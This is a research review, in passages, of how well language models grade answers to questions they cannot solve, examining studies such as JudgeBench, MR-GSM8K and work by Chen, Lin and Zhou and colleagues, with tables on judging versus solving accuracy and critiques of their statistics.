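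Such scores reflect more than difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested how well models' confidence separates their correct attempts from their incorrect ones. Among questions that the same number of other models had solved, the confidence models stated in words still had an average AUC of 0.74. But the difficulty measure was based on only three other models, so it had just four levels, and questions within a level could still differ in difficulty.

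### Tests on three kinds of question

Chen and colleagues measured AUC on answers that Anthropic's Claude Haiku, a smaller model than Sonnet, gave while the optimizer was rewriting Haiku's instructions. They had 210 answers to multiple-choice questions in research mathematics, 360 free-text answers to factual questions and 198 answers to GPQA-Diamond questions. The judge scored each answer, but the optimizer used the answer key to choose which instructions to keep, so the judge's scores didn't affect which answers there were to grade.

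The judge saw the content of the answers. In an early version of the test, it saw only the letter of the chosen option, which produced chance-level AUCs that did not reflect its ability.

| Questions | Judge | Solving accuracy | Upper bound | Observed AUC | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 | within questions |
| Factual | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 | within questions |
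| Factual | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 | within questions |
| GPQA-Diamond | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 | pooled |
| GPQA-Diamond | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 | pooled |

Sonnet graded at chance on research mathematics, where it solved barely more problems than guessing would, and clearly above chance on factual questions. The pooled AUC on factual questions was 0.855, which would have exceeded the bound, but it fell to 0.735 when difficulty was controlled for by comparing only answers to the same question. On mathematics the AUC was similar either way (0.457 pooled and 0.489 within questions).

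Four of the five results fall within the bound, but this is a weak test of the argument because a judge that graded at random would also fall within it whenever its solving accuracy was above 1/k. The argument's riskier prediction is that poor solvers cannot grade well, and only the mathematics result tests that.

The number of questions may also be small, since solving accuracies of 0.267, 0.567 and 0.633 match 8, 17 and 19 correct answers out of 30. If Sonnet attempted only 30 mathematics questions, its solving accuracy has a standard error of about 0.08, and a true value two standard errors higher would raise the bound from 0.54 to 0.64. The agreement between the observed and predicted values would then be less impressive than it looks at three decimal places.

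Haiku exceeded the bound on GPQA-Diamond by 0.10. Chen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Each question had only one candidate answer, so the AUC is pooled across questions and may reflect how difficult they were. Haiku may also have been more competent when grading than when solving alone, because the candidate's reasoning helped it.

Difficulty can explain the excess only if Haiku also gave lower scores to answers on questions that seemed hard. The candidate answered 141 of the 198 questions correctly. Even if every question Haiku solved as a judge were among those 141, it would accept 76% of the correct answers (0.540/0.712) and a third of the wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.71. A judge that only checks whether the candidate's answer matches its own therefore gains at most 0.02 from solving the same easy questions as the candidate, which is not enough to reach 0.79.

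The other explanation requires a larger rise in competence than Chen and colleagues state. They say that a competence of 0.66 while grading would put the bound above the observed AUC of 0.794, but their formula gives a bound of only 0.77 at that value. Reaching 0.794 takes a competence of about 0.69, which is still plausible because the candidate was also Haiku and got 71% of the same questions right with the optimizer's instructions.

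### Why benchmark accuracy overstates competence

The formula gives a misleading bound if the value of c is inaccurate. Sonnet's measured accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 0.626 to 0.840 when the quarter of questions it did not finish were left out. Using 0.840 in the formula would raise the bound from 0.75 to 0.89, and a developer would expect a much better judge.

Part of the remaining 0.626 may come from memory, because GPQA-Diamond is public and its questions may have appeared in training data. Chen and colleagues therefore tested Sonnet on hard physics, chemistry and biology questions from SuperGPQA, a newer and larger set, where it scored 0.547. They chose these questions to match GPQA-Diamond in subject and difficulty, so they think earlier exposure to GPQA-Diamond plausibly explains the 7.9-point difference. They acknowledge that an imperfect match may account for part of it.

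They also estimated competence from the AUC by inverting the formula, which didn't require the judge to solve any problems. For Sonnet, this gave 0.602, close to the other two estimates.

The methods gave different results for Haiku. It scored 0.540 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.353 on the SuperGPQA questions, but the backward estimate was 0.691. Chen and colleagues suggest that a weaker judge gains more from seeing a candidate's work. For example, a model that cannot find the right approach to a chemistry problem may be able to follow one that someone else has written down, and so reach an answer.

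The gap of 0.34 is a poor measure of that help. The backward estimate assumes that the formula is correct and uses the same pooled AUC that violated the bound, so any effect of difficulty on Haiku's scores would count as competence. A direct test would be to have the judge solve each problem twice, once with the candidate's work in view and once without.

### Four further judges

Chen and colleagues repeated the measurements with four judges from other developers. The table shows each judge's observed AUC, followed in brackets by the bound that their formula gives at that judge's measured solving accuracy.

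| Judge | Research mathematics | Factual | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.45 (0.46) | 0.75 (0.68) | 0.48 (0.58) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.32 (0.51) | 0.77 (0.67) | 0.55 (0.51) |
| MiMo-7B | 0.57 (0.44) | 0.67 (0.71) | 0.47 (0.61) |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 0.31 (0.43) | 0.80 (0.90) | 0.76 (0.82) |

These results follow the same broad pattern as Sonnet's. The judges solved 8–21% of the mathematics questions and none graded them well, while they solved 33–80% of the factual questions and graded those usefully. Solving more than 1/k of the questions is not enough to grade them well. MiMo-7B solved 42% of the GPQA-Diamond questions and DeepSeek-8B solved 37%, both well above the 25% expected from guessing, but they still graded at about chance.

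Four of the twelve results exceed the bound. All twelve are pooled because Chen and colleagues did not keep the individual scores for these judges. In their main tests, difficulty added 0.12 to 0.19 to the AUC on factual questions, which would be enough to explain the two factual results that exceed the bound. It added almost nothing on mathematics, so it is a less likely explanation for MiMo-7B's 0.57. However, MiMo-7B's measured solving accuracy of 11% is below the guessing rate, probably because unfinished attempts count as failures. If it can at least guess when grading, its bound would be 0.50, not far below its result.

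The low AUCs on mathematics need more explanation than Chen and colleagues give. They describe the range from 0.31 to 0.57 as near-random. If these judges graded as many answers as Sonnet did, an AUC of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.04. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the answers are to the same questions, but 0.31 and 0.32 are still far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

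They are even below 0.375, the formula's value for a judge that fails every five-option question, so evenly spread mistakes cannot produce them. Under the general version of the formula, Qwen-7B would have to share the candidate's wrong answer 57% of the time to get its result, compared with 20% under an even spread. These judges may have tended to pick the same wrong options as the candidate, or a few unusual questions may have dominated a small sample. If the values are real, the judges favoured wrong answers, which makes them worse than a coin flip.

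Chen and colleagues give particular weight to DeepSeek-V4-flash because its results differ so much between tasks. It solved 73% of GPQA-Diamond and graded answers to it well, but solved only 8% of the research mathematics and graded those answers badly. It is therefore not a bad judge in general. However, its failure to solve the mathematics may not be why it graded badly, since research mathematics may also be harder to check for other reasons. The 8% is also uncertain because V4-flash left most of the mathematics questions unfinished.

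### Letting the judge decide

In a small final trial, Chen and colleagues let judges decide which versions of the agent's instructions to keep. They compared the judges' decisions with decisions based on the answer key and with random ones, and ran each method three times on factual questions and twice on mathematics. A judge "passed" if the confidence interval for its within-question AUC was entirely above 0.5. A false accept keeps a version that makes the agent worse, and a false reject discards one that makes it better.

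| Questions | Decisions made by | AUC | Final score | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Answer key | – | 0.908 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Factual | Judge that passed | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Factual | Judge that failed | 0.620 | 0.842 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Factual | Random choice | – | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics | Answer key | – | 0.363 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed | 0.425 | 0.238 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
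| Mathematics | Random choice | – | 0.350 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The judge that passed never accepted a harmful version, while both judges that failed accepted at least one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the AUC predicts which kind of mistake a judge will make, but it did not predict the final score. On factual questions, the judge that passed finished below the one that failed, and random choice beat both, although the ranges for the judge that passed and for random choice overlap. On mathematics, the judge did worse than random choice in every run, but there were only two runs of each. The trial had too few runs to settle these questions, though it suggests what to test next.

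Yue and Vance found that a judge's false rejections can do serious damage, beyond wasting improvements, when its verdicts are used to train the model. In 814 training runs, they taught models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Among 750 training questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave twelve correct answers about capitals of former states, and one strict judge rejected eleven of them. When tested on new questions after training, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. In a less strict set-up, changing only the twelve verdicts from accept to reject raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

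The judge in that case gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but its cut-off for acceptance was above 98%. A judge can therefore reject correct answers to which it assigns a high probability because its cut-off is too strict, and the formula has no term for that.

### Where the argument applies

Chen and colleagues restrict the argument to questions with one correct answer, graded without a rubric or outside evidence. They accept that grading can be easier than solving when there is a simple test, such as checking the units of a result. Outside evidence can affect accuracy more than the choice of judge does. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the worst judge given the source material reached a balanced accuracy of 0.775 on a fact-checking benchmark, while the best judge without it reached 0.587.

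Written solutions to research mathematics are a harder case for the argument because the judge has no outside evidence. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, asked four judges to score solutions to research-level problems from 1 to 10. Each problem came with four correct and five incorrect solutions written by models, so a judge whose scores reflected only a problem's difficulty would have an AUC of 0.5. The four judges had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.71. Their scores distinguished correct from incorrect solutions much less well on the hardest problems, but still did so somewhat even where the judge almost never found the answer in 64 attempts.

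The formula predicts no separation there, so the judges must have used something besides their own final answers, most likely faults in the written steps. One of the four judges, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had no such advantage on two sets of problems built from theorems in mathematics papers. Its AUCs were 0.51 and 0.49, about what guessing would give. Those results are less certain because the correct answers came from agreement among models and no expert checked them.

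Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found a similar partial loss of accuracy on a broader range of requests, including software and logic problems. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash two revisions of a flawed answer, only one of which fixed the flaw. It preferred the fixed revision in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the flaw on its own, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed a user's feedback. A stronger Gemini model, given a description of the flaw, had judged which revisions fixed it.

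## How closely judging accuracy follows solving accuracy

If a judge must solve a question in order to grade it, its judging accuracy should rise and fall with its solving accuracy. Published results on this link range from strong to almost none, partly because they run three questions together:

- Do models that solve more questions also judge more accurately?
- Does a given model judge more accurately on the questions it solves than on the ones it misses?
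- Does that difference remain after allowing for how often the judged answers are correct?

### Comparing models with one another

*JudgeBench*, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, is often cited as evidence that better solvers are better judges. Its 350 pairs of answers cover college-level knowledge (154), reasoning puzzles (98), competition mathematics (56) and programming (42). GPT-4o answered each question several times, and Tan and colleagues kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. Each pair contains one right answer and one wrong one. Because GPT-4o wrote both, a judge gets little help from differences in style and none from favouring its own work.

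This selection assumes that a model which answers a question inconsistently will also struggle to tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, which is close to the assumption under test. Tan and colleagues checked this by building 270 more pairs from the attempts of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own, and fell from first to third of five judges. That fits the assumption, since Claude's pairs come from questions it answers unreliably. Models may also find it hard to spot the kind of mistake they tend to make.

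Most of the judges Tan and colleagues tested in 2024 did poorly. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% when told to write its own answer first, and Claude 3 Haiku scored 33.1%. Reasoning models did much better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.1%, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored between 70.6% and 80.9%, depending on how long it reasoned. Random guessing would score only about 25%, because a judge had to pick the right answer both times when shown the same two answers in each order. GPT-4o was therefore further above guessing than Tan and colleagues suggest, since they put guessing at 50% and describe GPT-4o as only slightly better.

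They then had four of the models answer the questions themselves. The last column of the table gives the score a judge would get if it were always right on the questions it solves and tossed a coin on the rest.

| Model | Solving accuracy | Judging score | Always right if solved, otherwise guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% |
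| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 55.2% |

The four models rank in the same order on solving and judging accuracy, and the correlation between the two is 0.99. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated, but four models is a very small sample, and two of them are almost tied as judges.

The close match between the two percentages also means less than it seems, because a judge can get answers right by guessing and a solver mostly cannot. Every model fell 8 to 11 points short of the imaginary judge, so each must have misjudged some questions it could solve or done worse than guessing on the ones it could not.

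The match also breaks down by subject. On programming questions, all four models scored 14 to 38 points lower as judges than as solvers. In mathematics, all four scored higher as judges. (Llama's published solving figures for mathematics and reasoning appear to be swapped, since 67.86% is a possible share of 56 questions but not of 98. With the correction, its advantage as a judge of mathematics is only two points.)

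Tan and colleagues also tested reward models, which are trained to score a response instead of writing a verdict. One built on Llama 3.1 8B got 62.3%, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B got 40.9%. Training may have improved judging without improving solving, but much of the 21-point difference could come from the reward model's higher chance of guessing correctly. It scores each response separately, so the order of the pair cannot change its choice, and guessing would give it 50% instead of 25%.

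### Where JudgeBench scores stand now

Scores have risen a lot since then. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on the same 350 pairs in March and April 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the correct labels in 96.4% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 95.6%. GPT-4o's score rose ten points from the original, to 66.7%, because Norman and colleagues took one verdict per pair and left out ties. Guessing would score 50% under that method.

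Even allowing for the easier scoring, the best judges now make few mistakes on this test. But the wrong responses all come from a 2024 model, and Zhou and colleagues found that judges catch weaker candidates' mistakes more easily. The pairs are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training. A score of 96% therefore doesn't show how well these judges would grade answers from models of their own generation.

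Norman and colleagues tested judges' agreement, consistency and bias but not their ability to solve problems, so the results can't show whether better solvers are better judges. The results are still a reason to be cautious about choosing a judge by its general reputation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 81.2%, slightly below the 83.1% scored by Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model from October 2025. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 at matching human preferences on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

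The link also looks weaker where questions have no single answer. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compares models' results on standard tests with how well they judge whether responses are safe. On two of the three datasets, general and multilingual knowledge had average correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 with judging, but no ability consistently predicted good judging across all three.

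### When nearly every model can solve the questions

In *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion from Tan and colleagues. They gave models 2,999 worked solutions to school mathematics questions, about half of them correct. A model had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, find the first wrong step and explain the error. Their MR-Score combines performance on the three tasks.

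DeepSeek-V2 and Claude 3 Sonnet solved nearly as many of the original questions as GPT-4, but their MR-Scores were more than 20 points lower. The table lists the correct-or-not verdicts separately from the combined score.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Balanced accuracy | MR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 69.5% | 91.8% | 81% | 50.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.6% | 83.0% | 75% | 38.3 |
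| DeepSeek-V2 | 60.1% | 87.2% | 74% | 29.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.1% | 89.8% | 62% | 23.5 |
| WizardMath 7B | 99.3% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.2 |
| MetaMath 70B | 7.8% | 0.3% | 4% | 0.0 |

On verdicts alone, DeepSeek-V2 trailed GPT-4 Turbo by only seven points, so most of its 21-point overall deficit came from locating and explaining errors. Claude 3 Sonnet still trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 18 points on verdicts.

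The models in the last two rows specialise in mathematics. MetaMath's 4% is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so it must usually have given no usable verdict. WizardMath accepted almost everything. Zeng and colleagues report that both seemed too closely fitted to the format of school mathematics answers to follow the grading instructions. Both models are therefore poor judges, but their results are little evidence of whether a model that understands its instructions can grade problems it can solve.

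Fewer than half of the solutions were to original school mathematics questions. Most of the rest were to altered versions that gave the answer and asked for a missing number, so a model's accuracy on the original set is not its solving accuracy on the questions it graded. The leading models all did well on the original set, so their solving accuracies were too close to explain large differences in judging. Zeng and colleagues show that models that solve equally well can differ in how well they judge. This is compatible with a strong link between solving and judging accuracy among models that differ widely in solving.

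### One judge on the questions it solved and missed

Lin and colleagues looked at individual questions as well as averages, because comparisons between models cannot show whether a judge grades more accurately on the questions it can solve. A larger model may solve and judge better simply because it is better at everything, including following instructions.

They tested eleven judges from the Llama, Mistral, Gemini and Gemma families on 21 tasks. Fourteen of the tasks come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, and three are school mathematics. Three other models (Ministral 8B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) each answered 100 questions per task, so each judge gave 4,200 verdicts on MMLU-Pro. They prompted each judge to solve the question before giving a verdict.

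In the other four tasks, which use chatbot conversations, "solving" means predicting which of two responses people preferred, and "judging" means checking another model's prediction. The results on MMLU-Pro and mathematics are therefore more relevant here.

On most tasks, the models that solved more questions also judged better, as in JudgeBench. Lin and colleagues split each judge's questions into those it had solved and those it had missed. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 88.75 on the questions it had solved and 32.74 on the ones it had missed. Across the eleven judges, the gap between the two scores ranged from 32 to 56 points.

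These gaps are inflated because F1 rises with the share of correct answers, and the candidates were probably right much more often on the questions the judge had solved. In a made-up example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones on every question:

- **Questions it solved:** 80 of 100 answers are correct. It accepts 72 of them and 10 wrong ones, for an F1 of 88.9.
- **Questions it missed:** 12 of 100 answers are correct. It accepts about 11 of them and 44 wrong ones, for an F1 of 32.3.

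This judge is no better at grading questions it can solve than questions it can't, yet its two scores almost match Llama's. Based on F1 alone, Llama's gap could have come entirely from the mix of answers, though the example doesn't prove that it did.

One gap in the results is meaningless because Mistral Medium 3 solved every question in one of the mathematics tasks and so had no missed questions to judge. The results table lists its F1 on missed questions as zero and its gap as 95.5 points.

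To separate the effects of the judge's and the candidate's success, Lin and colleagues divided the verdicts into four groups by whether each had solved the question. Judges generally graded more accurately when the candidate was right, whether or not they had solved the question themselves, partly because they tend to accept answers.

Judges did not always reject wrong answers to questions they had solved. The argument that grading requires solving rests on the assumption that a judge simply compares each answer with its own, but such a judge would have rejected all of these. On MMLU-Pro, the judges scored between 0.46 and 0.75 on this group, and Llama 3.1 405B scored about 0.6. Lin and colleagues call these scores F1, but they are probably plain accuracy, because F1 would be zero in a group with no correct answers.

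### Holding the candidate's correctness fixed

Lin and colleagues next measured how much of the link remains after allowing for whether the candidate was right. For each verdict, they recorded three yes-or-no facts as 1 or 0:

- G: the judge solved the question.
- J: the judge's verdict was right.
- A: the candidate's answer was right.

The correlation between G and J could be positive merely because both tend to be 1 when A is 1. A partial correlation removes that shared influence:

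r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √{[1 − r(G,A)²] × [1 − r(J,A)²]}

The numerator subtracts the part of the link that runs through the candidate's correctness. The denominator rescales the result to account for the variation A already explains. A value of 0 means no linear link remains, and a value of 1 means the remaining link is perfect.

Lin and colleagues report 33 values in the main text, one for each judge on each of MMLU-Pro, school mathematics and a writing task. Of these, 25 were below 0.3 and the other eight were between 0.3 and 0.5. On the other five datasets, 46 of 55 values were below 0.3. Lin and colleagues conclude that judging ability is "largely independent" of solving ability.

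The correlation between solving accuracy and judging accuracy is weak by the usual labels but clearly not zero. On MMLU-Pro, which had by far the most data, all eleven values were positive, ranging from 0.13 to 0.29. Each judge's three verdicts on a question are not independent, but even counting each of the 1,400 questions only once, the standard error would be about 0.03. The values on school mathematics varied much more, from 0.06 to 0.38, because most judges missed too few questions to give a stable estimate.

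A correlation of 0.28 also sounds smaller than it is. When both facts are yes-or-no, a correlation r corresponds to a difference in judging accuracy of

difference = r × √[j(1 − j) / g(1 − g)],

where g is the share of questions the judge solves and j is the share of its verdicts that are right. If a judge solves 75% of questions and gets 80% of its verdicts right, a correlation of 0.28 gives a difference of 0.28 × 0.924, or about 26 percentage points. Its judging accuracy is then 86.5% on the questions it solves and 60.6% on those it misses.

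| Correlation | Judging accuracy on solved questions | Judging accuracy on missed questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 83.0% | 71.0% |
| 0.28 | 86.5% | 60.6% |
| 0.50 | 91.5% | 45.4% |

With a correlation of 0.28, about half of the judge's wrong verdicts would come from the quarter of questions it answers incorrectly. For the correlation to reach 0.50, Lin and colleagues' threshold for "strong", the judge's grading accuracy on those questions would have to fall below 50%, so few useful judges could show a strong correlation by this standard.

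The calculation treats 0.28 as an ordinary correlation, but Lin and colleagues' values are partial correlations, so it illustrates the size of the effect and doesn't recover their judges' actual accuracies. It does help explain why their result seems to conflict with that of Krumdick and colleagues. The two effects are about the same size, but Lin and colleagues described theirs as a weak correlation, while Krumdick and colleagues described theirs as a large drop in accuracy on questions the judge missed. GPT-4o solved about 70% of the questions, and its accuracy in pairwise grading fell from about 89% on those to 65% on the ones it missed, which is a correlation of roughly 0.29.

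Two problems remain with the partial correlations. Lin and colleagues recorded only one attempt by the judge at each question, and the noise in that measure weakens the correlation. They also held the candidate's correctness fixed but not the question's difficulty, which could inflate the correlation. Hard questions may be difficult both to solve and to grade, and this would create a link even if solving a question didn't help the judge grade it.

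### How the link changes with difficulty

Zhou and colleagues took difficulty into account. They used 15 models, each as both judge and candidate, on 4,444 problems with definite answers. The problems came from 12 benchmarks: eight in mathematics, one in general knowledge and three in reasoning about written passages, logic and graduate-level science. They measured a problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average pass rate, so a low rate means a hard problem.

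Across all problems, the models that solved more also judged better, and the relation was close to a straight line. It changed when Zhou and colleagues looked at problems of similar difficulty:

- **Hard problems** (average pass rate 0.1 to 0.3): better solvers were hardly better judges. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 after some early gains, and in the other two areas it stayed flat.
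- **Medium problems** (0.4 to 0.5): judging accuracy rose steadily with solving accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9.
- **Easy problems** (0.8 to 0.9): the rise was steady until a model solved about 90% of the problems. Beyond that point, small gains in solving went with large gains in judging.

On the easiest problems, solving accuracy reveals little about judging accuracy because most models solve nearly everything. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both had solving accuracies close to 1.0 on mathematics problems with an average pass rate above 0.9, but their judging accuracies differed by about 0.1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that other skills matter here, such as noticing a subtle mistake in a well-written solution. The same thing happened in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, where models with similar solving accuracy differed widely in judging accuracy.

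Zhou and colleagues explain the results on the hard problems by arguing that reliable judging requires solving accuracy above a certain threshold. Even the best models solved no more than about 60% of these problems, which the researchers consider too low. The experiment can't confirm the threshold, because no model passed it.

The contrast between medium and hard problems may also be less sharp than the three descriptions suggest. The table compares Zhou and colleagues' approximate figures for two ranges of mathematics problems with the value that Chen and colleagues' formula gives for free-text answers, (1 + c)/2, where c is solving accuracy.

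| Average pass rate | Judge | Solving accuracy | Judging accuracy | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | A weaker solver | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Qwen3-32B | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

On the medium problems, an extra 30 points of solving accuracy brought only about five points of judging accuracy. At that rate, the 20-point difference on the hard problems would bring about three points, which would be hard to detect among 15 models. A correlation of 0.85 from 15 models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.95, so it is hard to distinguish from 0.9. The judges also gained much less from better solving than the formula predicts, which suggests that they often failed to use what they knew.

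On the hard reasoning problems, balanced accuracy fell below 0.5. Zhou and colleagues' explanation matches the argument that grading requires solving. If that argument is right, a judge that always picks a wrong option does worse than guessing. On the hard reasoning problems with three options, such a judge would have a balanced accuracy of 0.25. With ten options it would reach 0.44, which is one reason the drop did not appear on the general knowledge questions.

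These problems are unusual because models that solve a three-option problem less than 30% of the time do worse than guessing, so something must be drawing them to a wrong option. In one example, the premises state that platypuses are mammals, and the question is whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The official answer is "uncertain", because no premise says that a mammal cannot be a reptile. Only 12% of the models' attempts gave that answer. Llama 3.1 8B did, but Qwen2.5-72B judged it incorrect because its own answer was "no". The poor judging on such problems may reflect how judges handle trick questions more than how they handle difficult ones.

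The difficulty measure depends on the same models' solving results, which could distort the pattern. Zhou and colleagues found similar results when they instead measured difficulty by how much eight answers from one small model disagreed with each other, which requires no answer key.

The difficulty of the problems matters when choosing a judge. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong answers before picking one of the remaining answers at random. On the easiest and hardest mathematics problems, the two judges raised the share of correct answers by similar amounts, about ten percentage points at most. GPT-4o had a clear advantage only on problems of medium difficulty.

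### How far the results agree

Judging accuracy can be strongly linked to solving accuracy across models but only weakly linked within each model. Suppose every judge gets 86.5% of verdicts right on the questions it solves and 60.6% on those it misses, as in the earlier calculation, and judges differ only in how many questions they solve.

| Solving accuracy | Overall judging accuracy | Correlation within that judge |
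|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.5% | 0.29 |
| 75% | 80.0% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 83.9% | 0.21 |

Across these three judges, overall judging accuracy rises in a straight line with the share of questions solved. Within any one judge, the correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly is below 0.3, because the judge gives many wrong verdicts on questions it solved and many right ones on questions it missed. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes that variation. A judge that solves 30 percentage points more questions gains only about eight points of judging accuracy, close to the five that Zhou and colleagues found on medium problems.

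The results of Tan, Lin, Zhou and their colleagues mostly agree. Better solvers tend to be better judges when the models differ enough in solving accuracy. Each judge also tends to do better on questions it solves, though the advantage is much smaller than the raw F1 gaps. The low scores of the specialised mathematics models and the differences between programming and mathematics in JudgeBench don't fit this pattern, so solving accuracy is only a rough guide to judging accuracy and can't replace testing a model as a judge.

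None of these experiments shows that solving a question causes a judge to grade it better. A stricter test would compare how well judges that solved a question and judges that missed it grade the same answer. Difficulty would then be identical for both groups, and the test could adjust for each judge's general skill using its average on other questions. Lin and colleagues' data would allow this comparison because all eleven judges graded the same candidates' answers.

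## What a judge relies on when it cannot solve the problem

A chance-level score on questions the judge itself got wrong reveals little about how it reached its verdicts, because a judge that accepts every answer and one that rejects every answer both have a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Experiments point to four influences on a judge's verdicts: a habit of accepting answers, the apparent quality of the writing, the judge's own wrong solution, and mistakes the judge shares with the candidate.

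### Accepting by default

Lin and colleagues compared the share of answers each judge called correct with the share that were correct. All eleven judges called too many answers correct. The table gives the excess in percentage points for six of them, including the highest and lowest on MMLU-Pro.

| Judge | MMLU-Pro | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.0 | 3.7 |
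| Gemma 3 4B | 17.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 16.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.1 | 4.0 |

The excess equals the share of verdicts that were false acceptances minus the share that were false rejections, so Mistral Large 2 must have wrongly accepted at least 22% of all the answers it graded. If half of all those graded were wrong, it accepted at least 44% of the wrong ones. The judges tended to accept wrong answers even though the prompt told them to solve each question first.

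If 90% of the answers are correct, even a judge that accepts every answer has an excess of only ten points, so the lower figures for school mathematics don't show that the judges were stricter there.

A lenient judge can also appear more skilled than it is. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did better than the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash at grading correct answers to questions the judge itself had answered incorrectly. Lin and colleagues attribute this to Flash Lite's greater leniency, which was an advantage because all the answers in that group were correct.

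The excess covers both questions the judges solved and questions they missed. It shows a general tendency towards acceptance, but not whether that tendency is stronger on questions a judge cannot solve.

### Following style and apparent quality

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gave judges two worked solutions to a mathematics problem and asked whether both were correct, only the first, only the second, or neither. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) and MATH (competition problems). The results cover eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as both judge and candidate, and the judges saw every pair in both orders.

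Llama 3.1 70B gave the right verdict on 90% of GSM8K pairs, 74% of AQUA-RAT pairs and 61% of MATH pairs. The four best judges were right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were correct and did worst when both were wrong, which is consistent with a tendency to accept answers as correct.

When exactly one solution in a pair is correct, the relative strength of the two candidates also affects the judge's choice. Stephan and colleagues compared judging accuracy on these pairs with the difference in solving accuracy between the candidates. When the correct solution came from a much stronger candidate, judging accuracy sometimes approached 100%. When it came from the weaker candidate, judging accuracy was often below 20%, worse than picking one of the four verdicts at random. The difference in solving accuracy accounted for more than 78% of the variation in judging accuracy.

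A judge that always picks the stronger candidate's answer can look accurate. Suppose one candidate solves 80% of problems, the other solves 40%, and their successes are independent. When exactly one candidate is right, this judge picks the correct answer 86% of the time (0.48 out of 0.56), but the answers it picks are no better than the stronger candidate's own.

In every pair of models, each of the large judges picked the better model's answers more often, and the small judges did so in over 90% of pairs. But the answers they picked were barely more accurate than the better model's answers alone. The average gain was 0.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.9 for Qwen 2.5 14B. Such a judge can correctly rank two models but be of little use for deciding which of their answers to trust.

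The judge may favour polished writing, but other explanations are possible. Problems that a strong model gets wrong and a weak model gets right are unusual, and they may contain a trick that also misleads the judge. The weak model may also have reached the right answer through bad reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions, and a judge that detected this would reject the answer.

To test the effect of style more directly, Stephan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict each judge's verdict from the text of the two solutions. The classifiers correctly predicted 69–73% of verdicts from sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb, and 71–76% from which words appeared.

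The conclusion that judges decide largely independently of the reasoning is stronger than the evidence supports. If a judge labeled 60% of pairs "both correct", a classifier that always guessed "both correct" would score 60%, and the features would add only 10 to 15 points. Style can also predict whether a solution is right, because stronger models write differently, so even a judge that checked every step would be partly predictable from style. A better test would be to rewrite the same solution in several styles and check whether the verdict changes.

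Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in single grading. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. They used only problems that every candidate model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger candidate's mistakes did not come from a harder set of problems.

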